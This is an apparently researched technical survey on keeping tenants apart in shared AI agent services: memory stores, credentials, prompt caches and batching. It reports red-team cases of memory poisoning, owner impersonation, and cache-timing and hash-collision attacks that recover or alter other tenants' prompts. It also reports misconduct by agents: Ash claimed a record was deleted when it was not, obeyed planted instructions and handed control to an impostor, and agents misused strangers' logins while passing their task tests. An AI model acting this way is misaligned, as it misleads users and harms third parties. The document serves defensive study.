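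The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so the table shows which attacks are possible, not how often they succeed. NemoClaw's sandbox blocked several attacks on the host, but all the users' data sat together inside it. Separate message lists might not be enough either if the agent has a file tool that can open every user's session logs.

The choice of model changed some results. With OpenClaw, the second user obtained the secret with all four models tested. With IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after the researchers reworded the request, and GPT-5.5 fetched the secret but returned only a redacted version. In the GPT-5.5 test, the software had already let another user's data into the context, and only the model's redaction kept the secret from the second user. The researchers had a limited budget for further attempts.

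Within a session, each agent kept the data from all its tools in one context, and summarising removed some of it only by accident. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each tool call in a fresh context that contains only the data the call needs, with each piece labelled by source.

### How long-term memory works

Long-term memory carries selected information from one conversation into later ones. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software retrieves notes before the agent acts and saves new ones afterwards. A note might be a preference, a fact such as the clinic's closing time, or a solved task with its code. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes its curated long-term file, daily logs and search tool. Before OpenClaw compresses an overlong context, it prompts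 the agent to save anything important.

Larger services usually keep notes in a vector database. A separate model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the software computes an embedding *q* for it and compares it with each note's embedding *e*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

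sim(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|).

The database returns the *k* notes with the highest scores, and the software puts their text into the context. The score depends only on meaning, so if the accountant and the receptionist both ask about Friday deadlines, each one's notes match the other's question well.

The database therefore needs a separate ownership rule. *AIM* (2026), a memory design for multiple users and agents, stores each note's text, embedding, owning user and agent, public or private label, keywords and timestamp. The simplest rule for reading lets users read public notes and their own. In *AIM*, only the user who created a note can change or delete it, even if it is public.

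The search results depend on when the software applies the rule. If it filters first, it ranks only the notes that the user may read and returns the best *k*. If it ranks first and then discards what the user may not read, the result is just as private but may be empty, because other people's notes can fill the top *k*. If it doesn't filter at all, the search covers everyone's notes.

Commercial systems differ in how much they rely on this filter. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all memories in the same physical storage and separates them by identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. Section one's table labels this arrangement "partitioned by an identifier."

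*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how well one system enforced the boundaries between fleets, or groups of agents, and the finer limits within one customer's account. None of 80 attempts crossed from one fleet to another. Within an account, 164 searches should have stayed inside an agent's permitted scope, but 43.9 percent returned results from outside it. The searches also missed 14.3 percent of the 28 results they should have found. An organisation that needs isolation among its own staff, such as a hospital, should test both kinds of limit.

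This kind of leak has well-understood remedies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises MemLeak, a study with synthetic users that traced leaks to searches that covered all users' notes. Dividing the store by user, filtering searches by owner, and checking the owner of each returned note could each block the leak. The last is the same kind of safeguard that OpenAI added in 2023.

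*Memory as Middleware* argues that isolation must cover consolidation, publication, deletion and audit as well as search. Consolidation merges several notes into one, and a note that combines two people's remarks has no single owner for a filter to check. To address this, *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that writing to shared memory may preserve or narrow the group that can read something, but must never silently widen it.

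### How a harmless preference changes someone else's answer

When memory is shared on purpose, a filter that works correctly can still let problems through. Suppose the clinic's staff share one agent and one memory. The clinic registered 40 new patients in each month of 2025 and 60 in each of January and February 2026. On 1 March 2026, the manager asks how many patients joined last year and adds that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent writes a database query for those dates, gets 520, and saves the question, the manager's explanation and the query.

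That afternoon, a bookkeeper preparing the annual return for 2025 asks how many patients joined last year. The question closely matches the manager's, so the search returns the manager's note first. The agent reuses the stored query and answers 520, but the correct figure for 2025 is 480. No private data passed between the sessions, the manager did nothing wrong, and 520 looks plausible.

The example adapts one from *No Attacker Needed*, in which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens under controlled conditions. They wrote 34 conventions that are sensible for one user and wrong for another. Some redefined a term, some changed how the agent rounded or grouped data, and some changed its working method. For each convention, they chose up to three later tasks that the agent solved correctly without it, and ran each task three times. The comparison is a small version of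 Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test, which checks whether deleting the first user's commands changes the second user's output.

The agent used GPT-4o. Users shared a bank of solved queries in two hospital databases and the whole conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers also tested a sanitiser, a language model that rewrites each interaction before storage to remove personal conventions.

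| Data | What users shared | Runs contaminated | With the sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | Solved queries, including code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | Solved queries, including code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |

The sanitiser worked well on conversation because the convention was contained in the words it removed. With stored code, it could delete the manager's explanation but leave the date range in the query. A working method was even harder to remove because it shaped the whole program rather than a single line. On eICU without the sanitiser, 98 percent of failures were wrong answers that a user would have no obvious reason to doubt. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41 percent of failures.

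These rates don't predict how often an office would have this problem, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors, paired them with related tasks, and tested one model that is now old. But the problem comes mainly from what the software stores and supplies to the model, so a better model would not necessarily avoid it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models of very different sizes and found contamination in all of them, at rates from 20 to 100 percent, but found none when the planted material had no name attached.

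*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled each preference with its source and told the model to treat other people's preferences as weak hints, but agents still sometimes misapplied them. In one case, an agent applied another user's preference for business-class flights.

### Another user's password in memory

An agent that recalls the wrong preference may give a bad answer, but one that recalls another user's password can act in that user's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this risk in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers put 763 past logins into one store and measured separately whether another user's password reached the context, whether the agent used it, and whether that user's account changed.

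In the main configuration, the search returned another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps that a task needed. Across 54 configurations, the figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 percent, and only dividing the store by user prevented these leaks. The agents rarely used the logins they received, though. An agent using a DeepSeek model misused a login in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

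The researchers then built a harder test, in which they replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login, under a heading that presented it as the user's record. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, used this login in 80 to 94 percent of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43 percent. Runs that caused harm could still be scored as successes. In one, the agent bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests.

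Naming the owner in the sentence that contained the login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. A label at the end of the line worked less consistently, reducing misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7 but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers labeled the stranger's login with the requester's name, one model used it in 13 of 35 runs and another in 19 of 35. Labels therefore have to come from an authenticated session, not the model's guess. So et al. regard owner names as a second layer behind access control. The stress test was deliberately extreme, and misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own login was also present.

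### Poisoned memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker uses the same path on purpose, planting text in an agent's stored state so that it affects a later task. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker needed only ordinary queries to put harmful records into a memory bank that other users' sessions later searched.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests attacks in which harmful content enters an agent's state in one interaction and takes effect in a later one, possibly after an innocent request. A test that ends with the first conversation would miss the later effect. The paper compares content planted in the session's context, long-term memory and reusable skills. Leading agents remained vulnerable in all three, even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded against them. They were most vulnerable to content planted in skills.

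The kind of planted material also affects how long it lasts. *Persistent Semantic Entities* found that models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training, but not planted preferences or personas. This makes sense, since a model's training gives it no way to check whether a particular user likes short answers.

Separate memory stores prevent one customer from directly poisoning another's memory. A web page or email can still poison the memory of the user whose agent reads it, because the agent writes the malicious note into that user's own store. Removing the memory tool does not always prevent harmful content from spreading either. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security* describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions, and some agents passed these goals to later agents through shared files after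 the researchers had disabled the memory interface.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues saw such failures develop during a two-week study in early 2026, in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents over email and the chat service Discord. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents fail. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and owner, but several people could talk to it.

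One agent, Ash, published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the names were still in the current session's context, and Ash later revealed in another conversation that it knew that researcher. Deleting a memory file does not delete the message history, and a user who is told the information was deleted is unlikely to know that the history remains.

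In another case, keeping conversations separate caused the harm. A researcher copied the owner's display name, and Ash noticed in their existing channel that the account number was wrong. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. It took the researcher for the owner, erased its own memory files and handed over administrative control. Keeping the two histories apart was reasonable, but Ash should have had the facts needed to identify the owner in both. The researchers suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions.

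An attacker can also poison an agent's memory through a link to a document that the attacker can edit. A researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link to a jointly written "constitution" in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to include instructions to act against other agents and remove people from the server, and Ash complied. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The edits did not change the memory file, so a scan of it would have found only the link.

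Separate message histories did not protect data in a shared mailbox. A person with no authority over Ash obtained a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Other attempts failed; for example, one agent rejected more than 14 variations of text that imitated administrator commands.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. The software was at an early stage and each agent had a single owner, so the cases are weak evidence of how well a commercial service separates its tenants. They are more relevant to offices where several people use one assistant and it has to work out whose instructions to follow.

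### Separate stores, labels and expiry

A separate store for each user is the most reliable protection against mixed-up memories, but it prevents colleagues from benefiting from each other's work. *PiSAs* (2026) measured this trade-off with agents that serve several users. Adding a mixture of private and shared memory raised task completeness from 58.9 to 65.5 percent and roughly halved the number of messages between agents. The rate at which information became visible to people who should not see it also rose, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for private memory alone. Instructions to respect privacy did not eliminate the leaks. Some of the gain in completeness may come from having any memory at all, so an operator should try private memory before adding shared memory.

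It is hard to decide in advance what is safe to share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns one member's preferred settings for crystallography experiments and writes them into a common playbook. The settings may reveal an unpublished project, even though they look like harmless technical advice. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) includes this difficulty in a test that plants private facts in each user's workspace and traces whether they reach that user's memory or somebody else's. The privacy labels come from individual people's survey responses, so the same kind of fact may be private for one user but not for another, and no fixed list of sensitive topics could sort such facts correctly.

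Provenance labels, which record who wrote a note and for what task, let people share more selectively. They are technically feasible, since the system tested in *Governed Shared Memory* identified the writer correctly every time. But the results on passwords and preferences show that a model may ignore a label, so the database should enforce it before the note reaches the context. Jing and colleagues similarly suggest that dividing memory may be more durable than filtering prompts. Labels should also record the conditions under which a note holds. The bookkeeper's agent would have needed to know both that the manager had written the definition and that it applied to only one question.

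An expiry date limits how long a mistake or a planted instruction can remain in memory. It would not have helped the bookkeeper, who asked on the same day, and a short limit also discards lessons that took time to learn. It works best for facts that go out of date anyway, such as a temporary rota. Expiry works only if the software also deletes summaries and copies made from the expired note. If a note links to a document, the software must keep a fixed copy or check the document again each time the agent opens it.

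The clinic could sensibly keep each staff member's preferences and logins in a separate store, and put opening hours and approved procedures in a shared store that only the manager can change. An agent could propose a note for the shared store, and the manager would decide whether to publish it. Solved queries could also be shared if each came with its definitions and the agent wrote new code for each request. Yang and colleagues suggest regenerating solutions this way, though it loses some of the time that shared memory was meant to save.

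## Prompt caches on the model server

Tenants with separate sandboxes and memory stores usually still send their requests to the same model server. To save time, the server may keep the work it did on one request and reuse it for another. If the two requests come from different tenants, the speed of the second reply can reveal what the first tenant sent. A cache that wrongly matches two requests can also give the second tenant a wrong answer.

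### What the server stores

A language model processes text as tokens. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again whenever it processes a later token. The server stores them in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them for the whole conversation each time it generates a token.

A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How do you do?", where the two "do"s have different keys and values because different words precede them. Two requests that begin "I enjoy" have the same keys and values for those two words, however they continue. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache after finishing a reply. When a new request begins with the same text, the server loads the stored keys and values and computes only the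 rest. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the stored keys and values are the ones it would have computed.

The server has to process the entire prompt before it can produce the first token of a reply. A cache hit, meaning a match with stored text, lets it skip part of this work, so the first token arrives sooner. The rest of the reply comes at the usual speed. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that a hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds and a hit on 4,096 saved about 300, in tests of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one GPU.

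Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the timing difference grows with the length of the repeated text and the size of the model. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It also faded on a busy server, where queues and batching (processing several requests together) cause larger delays. But a customer may not need to time replies, because many services charge less for cached tokens and state their number in each reply. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, reported that OpenAI's discount was 90 percent for its GPT-5 models.

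Agents benefit from prefix caching more than most applications because each request starts with long, fixed instructions and tool descriptions. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 of these fixed openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that anyone could reproduce. Some services cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens, which these agents' prompts exceed before the user's private text begins.

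A semantic cache stores complete answers. It searches earlier questions by embedding, as memory databases do, and if one is similar enough, it returns the old answer without running the model. This saves more work than prefix caching, but the answer was written for a different question and perhaps a different person. While a prefix hit between tenants affects only the speed and price of a reply, a semantic hit gives one tenant the text of another's answer, including any personal details in it.

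### How the server recognises a repeated beginning

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers, divides each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens. It gives each block a key, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from the block's contents. (These lookup keys have nothing to do with the keys in "keys and values".) The documentation page vLLM's *prefix caching* lists what goes into a block's key: the key of the block before it, the block's own tokens, and any extra data, such as the fingerprint of an image. The application can also add a salt, an arbitrary value that enters the key of the first block. For plain text, the keys are

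*k*₁ = H(*s*, *t*₁) and *k*ᵢ = H(*k*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ) for every later block,

where H is the hash function, *t*ᵢ the tokens in block *i* and *s* the salt, if there is one. Since each key includes the previous one, two blocks match only if everything before them matches too, salt included.

Suppose the accounting firm and the clinic use agents that begin with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions. The first 992 tokens fill 62 blocks. Without a salt, the keys for these blocks are the same for both tenants, so whichever tenant comes second can reuse all 62. The 63rd block contains the last 8 tokens of the instructions and the first 8 of the tenant's own text, so its key differs. If each tenant has its own salt, their first keys differ, so all the later keys differ too and the tenants share no blocks. Each can still reuse its own 62 blocks on its next request. At the speed Sun and Xiao measured, separate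 salts would make the second tenant's first reply about 66 milliseconds slower, and the server would have to store the instructions twice.

If those instructions match, the firm learns only that someone else uses the same agent. Sun and colleagues point out that a match on confidential text can confirm that a secret set of instructions is in use, that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine, or that someone is working on a particular document. A match doesn't identify the customer, although the firm can easily work this out if only two tenants share the cache. The information also expires, since providers say they keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

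### Early experiments and the 2024 audit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed in a laboratory that a shared cache could expose the text of other users' prompts. They ran SGLang, another open-source model server, on one GPU and simulated several users. SGLang served requests with the longest cached match first, so the order of its replies depended on what others had sent. One simulated user recovered other users' prompts in 95 percent of cases without background knowledge. When that user knew the template around a prompt, the rate was 99 percent, including partial recoveries. These rates depend on the server's memory, traffic and scheduling rule, so they don't carry over to a commercial service with many machines. The researchers informed SGLang's developers and three providers, and ByteDance acknowledged the problem.

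Gu, Li and colleagues tested the APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service) of 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* reports the results, and the peer-reviewed version was published in 2025 as *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. The researchers filled their prompts with random letters, so an accidental match with a real customer's text was practically impossible.

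The audit compared two sets of response times, one from prompts that the service might have cached and one from new prompts. Let *D*hit and *D*miss be the distributions from which the two sets come. The hypotheses are

H₀: *D*hit = *D*miss (the service does not cache prompts) and H₁: *D*hit ≠ *D*miss (it does).

To choose between them, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*hit(*t*) be the fraction of possibly cached prompts that get a reply within *t* seconds, and *F*miss(*t*) the same fraction for new prompts. The test statistic is the largest value of *F*hit(*t*) − *F*miss(*t*) at any *t*. For example, if 80 percent of the possibly cached prompts and 30 percent of the new ones get a reply within half a second, the statistic is at least 0.5. The test converts this into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if H₀ is true. They collected 250 response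 times for each set and rejected H₀ only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, with a stricter limit where they ran several tests.

The researchers varied which accounts sent the first and second prompts to test for caching for one user, between users in the same organisation, and between organisations. They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between organisations: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had caches that were shared within an organisation but not between organisations.

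The timing differences also revealed the type of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not published, because only one type of model allows cache hits on prompts with the same beginning and different endings. Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited 60 days before releasing their results. Several providers made changes in that time, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

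The audit's positive results are strong evidence of caching because its threshold made false alarms very unlikely. Its negative results are weaker evidence because network noise can hide a real timing difference, and a service may send two requests to different machines with separate caches. For example, the test did not detect prompt caching at DeepSeek, which had already announced it.

### Relays that combine their customers

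By 2026, the large providers had set boundaries for their prompt caches. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation in August gave the organisation as the boundary. Anthropic's gave the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, for customers who use its API directly. Pennas and colleagues list the subscription for Azure, the account for Amazon Bedrock and the project for Google's Vertex AI. vLLM has no such boundary by default but offers salts as an option. Its developers added them after researchers registered the timing leak as a security vulnerability.

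A provider can enforce these boundaries only between customers it can tell apart. If the company that runs the agent for the firm and the clinic sends both tenants' requests through one account, the provider treats them as one customer. A relay, also called an API gateway, gives its customers access to many providers' models and often forwards their requests under its own credentials, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. Pooled credentials for tools can merge customers in a similar way.

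Fahey tested whether this happened at OpenRouter, a large relay, in November and December 2025, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey sent requests from pairs of accounts directly to the provider, then through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's credentials, and finally through OpenRouter with each customer's own credentials. For each setup, Fahey checked response times and the reported number of cached tokens.

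| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Reported hits on 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits on all requests that reported a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times | No sharing detected |

The providers' isolation worked as designed, but OpenRouter's use of shared credentials defeated it. Fahey informed OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report. The rate of cache hits between accounts at OpenAI was low, but because the prompts were random, even one hit means the caches were not fully separate. The study also confirms that timing can be an unreliable sign of caching. At OpenAI, response times did not show caching even within one account, although the reported token counts did. At Groq, cached replies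 in one test were slower on average than new ones.

Sun and colleagues looked for the point at which a relay stops distinguishing between its customers. They relied mainly on the reported counts, which network delays don't affect, and controlled both accounts in each test. They first ran five open-source relay programs: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None assigns credentials by customer unless the operator configures it to. When two customers shared a credential, all five programs let one customer get cache hits on the other's text, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In NewAPI and LiteLLM, the researchers then gave each customer a separate identity at the provider, and the hits between customers stopped.

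A relay can also lose the customer's identity at later stages of forwarding a request. Some operators spread requests over a pool of credentials. In six trials with a pool of two, customers shared cached text in the three trials where the software happened to pick the same credential for both, and in none of the others. Some relays forward requests to a second relay, which can replace the customer's identifier with its own. Isolation can also vary between routes within one program. Sub2API kept customers apart on its route to Grok models, but its general OpenAI route passed on a cache identifier that both customers shared. An operator therefore has to test every route, including fallback routes.

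The researchers chose 28 proprietary models from OpenRouter's popularity rankings before seeing any results. They found cache hits between accounts for 12 models, which carried 33.7 percent of the group's tokens. One model showed no hits on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The test used a single pair of accounts, so the figures don't measure what fraction of OpenRouter's requests were exposed. On one commercial relay, the researchers also recovered eight words they had planted, each from a known list of four. They found no stable setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

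Direct access doesn't guarantee separation either. At one unnamed provider, a second team's requests showed 832 more cached tokens than the usual background of 128. Both teams had used the same conversation identifier, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether that caused the increase.

A relay can't always give each customer a separate cache by opening more accounts. OpenAI doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, but on Amazon's and Google's clouds it separates them only by organisation. If a relay has more customers than separate caches, some customers must share. With 101 customers and 100 workspaces, at least two customers share a cache.

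### Caches that change the answer

In all these cases the model's answers were correct. Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You* (2026), studied caches that return the wrong stored data. They found that several widely used programs could give two different inputs the same key, because for speed they used hash functions that don't reliably prevent this. When two keys match, the server loads numbers it computed from one text while it processes another. The model then answers as if it had read the first text, so one tenant's instruction can affect another's reply. The affected tenant's prompt would look normal in a log, because the prompt itself hasn't changed.

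Images had a simpler flaw, because vLLM computed an image's key from its pixels in order and left out its width and height. A picture 2 pixels wide and 8 high can contain the same 16 values in the same order as one that is 4 by 4, so the two would get the same key even though they look different. In one test, a model asked to find dogs in photographs missed one because the cache supplied results computed earlier for a distorted picture.

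Semantic caches can return a wrong answer even without such a flaw, because they are designed to accept approximate matches. The researchers tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with 100 customer-service questions about cancelling a subscription. After they stored misleading answers to similar questions, an average of 66 percent of the customers' questions matched a misleading entry. A stricter similarity threshold reduced these matches, but also the useful ones. Honest users could cause the same problem by accident, as with the manager's definition of "last year" in the clinic's memory.

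Several developers have fixed the flaws that the researchers reported:

- vLLM first added an option to include a random value in the keys and later one to use SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same output. This takes an extra 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 0.2 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt, which is far less than a hit saves.
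- vLLM also includes an image's dimensions in its key.
- GPTCache added an optional check in which a language model reviews each match. In the researchers' test it cut the rate of misleading matches from 66 to 27 percent, but it can delay the reply by 0.2 to 3 seconds, which uses up much of the time a semantic cache saves.

Giving each tenant a separate cache limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, because a wrong entry can then affect only the tenant that created it. For a semantic cache, this means filtering stored answers by owner before the search, as a memory database should.

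### What each defence costs

To stop timing leaks, operators can restrict which blocks tenants share, or allow sharing and try to disguise cache hits. The overhead figures in the table come from different models and workloads, so they are only rough.

| Defence | What another tenant can still detect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| A salt for each tenant | Nothing through cache hits, if every request carries the right salt | 2.29 to 3.14 times the token cost of full sharing (Sun and colleagues) |
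| A salt that starts after the public instructions | Which public instructions someone uses | 1.7 to 2.5% more than full sharing (Sun and colleagues) |
| Restrictions on text that several tenants have used (CacheSolidarity) | A first match, and text in the first block | Within 5 to 10% of full sharing in speed and hit rate (Pennas and colleagues) |
| Restrictions on text that looks sensitive (SafeKV) | Text that the software wrongly considers harmless | 1.8 s on average to check text that simple rules can't classify (Pennas and colleagues) |
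| Delaying only the replies that hit | Time saved for other requests in the queue | No faster replies from other tenants' text |
| Random delays for all replies | Very little, if the delays are long enough | 0.15 to 4.9 s per reply on average (Sun and Xiao) |

Separate salts lower the cache hit rate more when tenants have more text in common. In one of Pennas and colleagues' workloads, users repeated their own prompts but shared no text with each other, and separate salts barely lowered the hit rate. In another, all the repetition was between users, and the hit rate fell to zero.

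The high cost in the first row comes from agents' long instructions. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from public conversations, each preceded by the instructions of one of five agents. They assumed that reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal token price and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price. At those rates, 8,000 tokens of instructions cost as much as 800 normal tokens to read and 10,000 to write. With full separation, every tenant pays for its own write.

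Starting the salt only where private text begins avoids most of this overhead. The shared part must end at a block boundary. In the example of the firm and the clinic, the 63rd block contains 8 public and 8 private tokens, so the operator can share only the first 992 tokens. The operator also has to know which text is public, because a date or a retrieved document that the software inserts into the instructions could reveal something about the tenant.

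Application developers can get a similar effect without controlling the server. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends placing an identifier for the user or session directly after the fixed instructions, so that text after it matches only for that user or session. The identifier should be hard to guess and change from time to time. Unlike a salt outside the prompt, the identifier is text that the model has to read, so it may affect the answers. When Sun and colleagues put two kinds of marker into the prompts of local models, correct answers on a set of simple tasks fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial with a commercial model showed no such effect.

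### Sharing some text and not the rest

Selective sharing is meant to keep the speed of a common cache for harmless text. SafeKV checks prompts for personal information, first with simple rules and then, if necessary, with a language model, and keeps text private until the check is finished. In Pennas and colleagues' tests, it protected 96.95 percent of the prompts that contained secrets. It missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which are common in a clinic. The researchers built their own version because SafeKV's code wasn't public. In most tests, their version ran on the same GPU as the main model, so the original may be faster.

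CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues designed, records which user created each block and ignores the meaning of the text. The first time another user's request matches a block, the server reuses it as usual and marks it. After that, other users can reuse text up to the marked block, but beyond it they can reuse only blocks they created themselves. The bookkeeping takes 0.007 milliseconds per request. CacheSolidarity protected 96.12 percent of prompts with secrets, but it can't protect a secret in the first block or one that another user matches on the first attempt. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for anyone who needs complete security.

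In November 2026, Sun and Xiao judged such designs more severely. They measure a leak by its advantage, which is the probability that an observer answers "cached" when a text is in the cache, minus the probability that the observer answers "cached" when it is not. An observer who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. They measured an advantage of about 0.98 for the first match under CacheSolidarity. The marks created another leak, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because they change how much of a later request the server can reuse. A defence that protects 96 percent of a sample of prompts can still fail completely for a particular text.

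### Why delaying a hit does not hide it

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying each reply that hits the cache so that it takes as long as it would have without a hit. Customers would no longer get faster replies because of each other's text, but the provider would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao show that the saved time becomes visible elsewhere.

A tenant with requests queued behind a cache hit can detect the time the hit saves, even if the server delays its reply to the hit. Suppose the server handles three requests one after another, and each normally takes 100 milliseconds, so they finish after 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds. If the first hits the cache and takes 68 milliseconds less, the server starts the second after 32 milliseconds and finishes it at 132 and the third at 232. Every request behind the hit finishes 68 milliseconds earlier, even if the server holds back the first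 reply until 100 milliseconds. Real servers process requests in batches, but the effect is the same. In an experiment with 16 requests behind a hit on 1,024 tokens, each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

The researchers also replayed a record of real traffic on one vLLM server. At loads up to half the server's capacity, a single test detected with an advantage of at least 0.98 whether a known text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The response time of the request that hit the cache was almost useless under that load, giving an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens. CacheSolidarity can switch off its protection when hits and misses take about the same time, so it might do so while other requests in the queue still reveal the hit.

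With four servers, the method's advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.60 and 0.71, even though the system sent matching requests to the same machine. When the server was near full capacity, the method often failed because the server had already deleted the text. The method can check only for a text that the observer already has, and the researchers did not test it on a commercial service.

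To hide a cache hit, random delays have to be much longer than the time the hit saves. The KVGov design adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and its author reported that this stopped an earlier attack in simulation. Against the new method, the attacker's advantage stayed at about 0.99 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 9 to 16 times the time saved to reduce that advantage to 0.1. An observer can remove much of the noise by averaging over several requests.

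They also proved that no cleverer disguise can give tenants the speed without the leak. Their argument uses Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Compare a world in which other tenants have sent a certain text with one in which they have sent different text of the same length. If a tenant's replies are faster in the first world, the tenant can use the difference to tell the two worlds apart. More precisely, suppose that no observer can tell whether one account sent the text with an advantage above ε, and that *k* other accounts sent it. The average benefit to a tenant is then at most

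*R* × *k* × ε,

where *R* is the range of possible benefits. If a reply can take at most 1,000 milliseconds, three other accounts have sent the text and the permitted advantage is 0.01, the tenant gains at most 30 milliseconds on average. If the permitted advantage is zero, it gains nothing. The proof covers tenants whose rate of requests the provider limits, and it holds however the provider uses their identities.

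A provider could in principle hide all cache hits between tenants and still avoid the repeated work. The server would hold each reply until the time it would have been ready without those hits. Because the server can't calculate this time exactly, it has to add a small pause to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server these pauses would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. The design might suit a provider that wants to save electricity, but not one that needs the capacity.

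Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other. The software that knows the boundaries between groups should supply the salt, and the server should apply it. A company that runs vLLM for the firm and the clinic can send a different salt with each tenant's requests. This may not be possible on a commercial API, because none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered customers a salt that the provider enforces as a security boundary. OpenAI accepts a cache identifier with each request, but the identifier only influences which server handles the request, so two tenants with different identifiers can still share a server. The company would have to give each tenant its own workspace or organisation at the provider, as far as the provider's limits allow, or ask each tenant to use its own account.

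## Batches, accelerator memory and common weights

With a salt for each tenant, the accounting firm and the clinic no longer reuse each other's cached text. The server may still process their requests in the same batch, in one pass through the model on the same chip.

### Why servers batch requests

An accelerator, such as a GPU, generates a reply one token at a time. For each token it fetches the model's weights from its main memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that a server can spread this time over several users by using the same weights for all of them at once, though the chip must still read a separate KV cache for each user. The server groups the users' requests into a batch and computes one new token for each request in every step.

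The arithmetic itself keeps the requests apart. Suppose the server puts the numbers for each request's current token into a table *X*, with one row per request. Most of the model's work consists of multiplying this table by a table of weights *W*. Row *i* of the result is

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*W*,

which involves no other row of *X*. If the accountant has row 1 and the receptionist row 2, the accountant's numbers never enter the receptionist's result. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier tokens, could mix conversations, so the server restricts it to tokens from the same one. In a model that sends every token through all its weights, one request's computations therefore cannot affect another's, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, point out.

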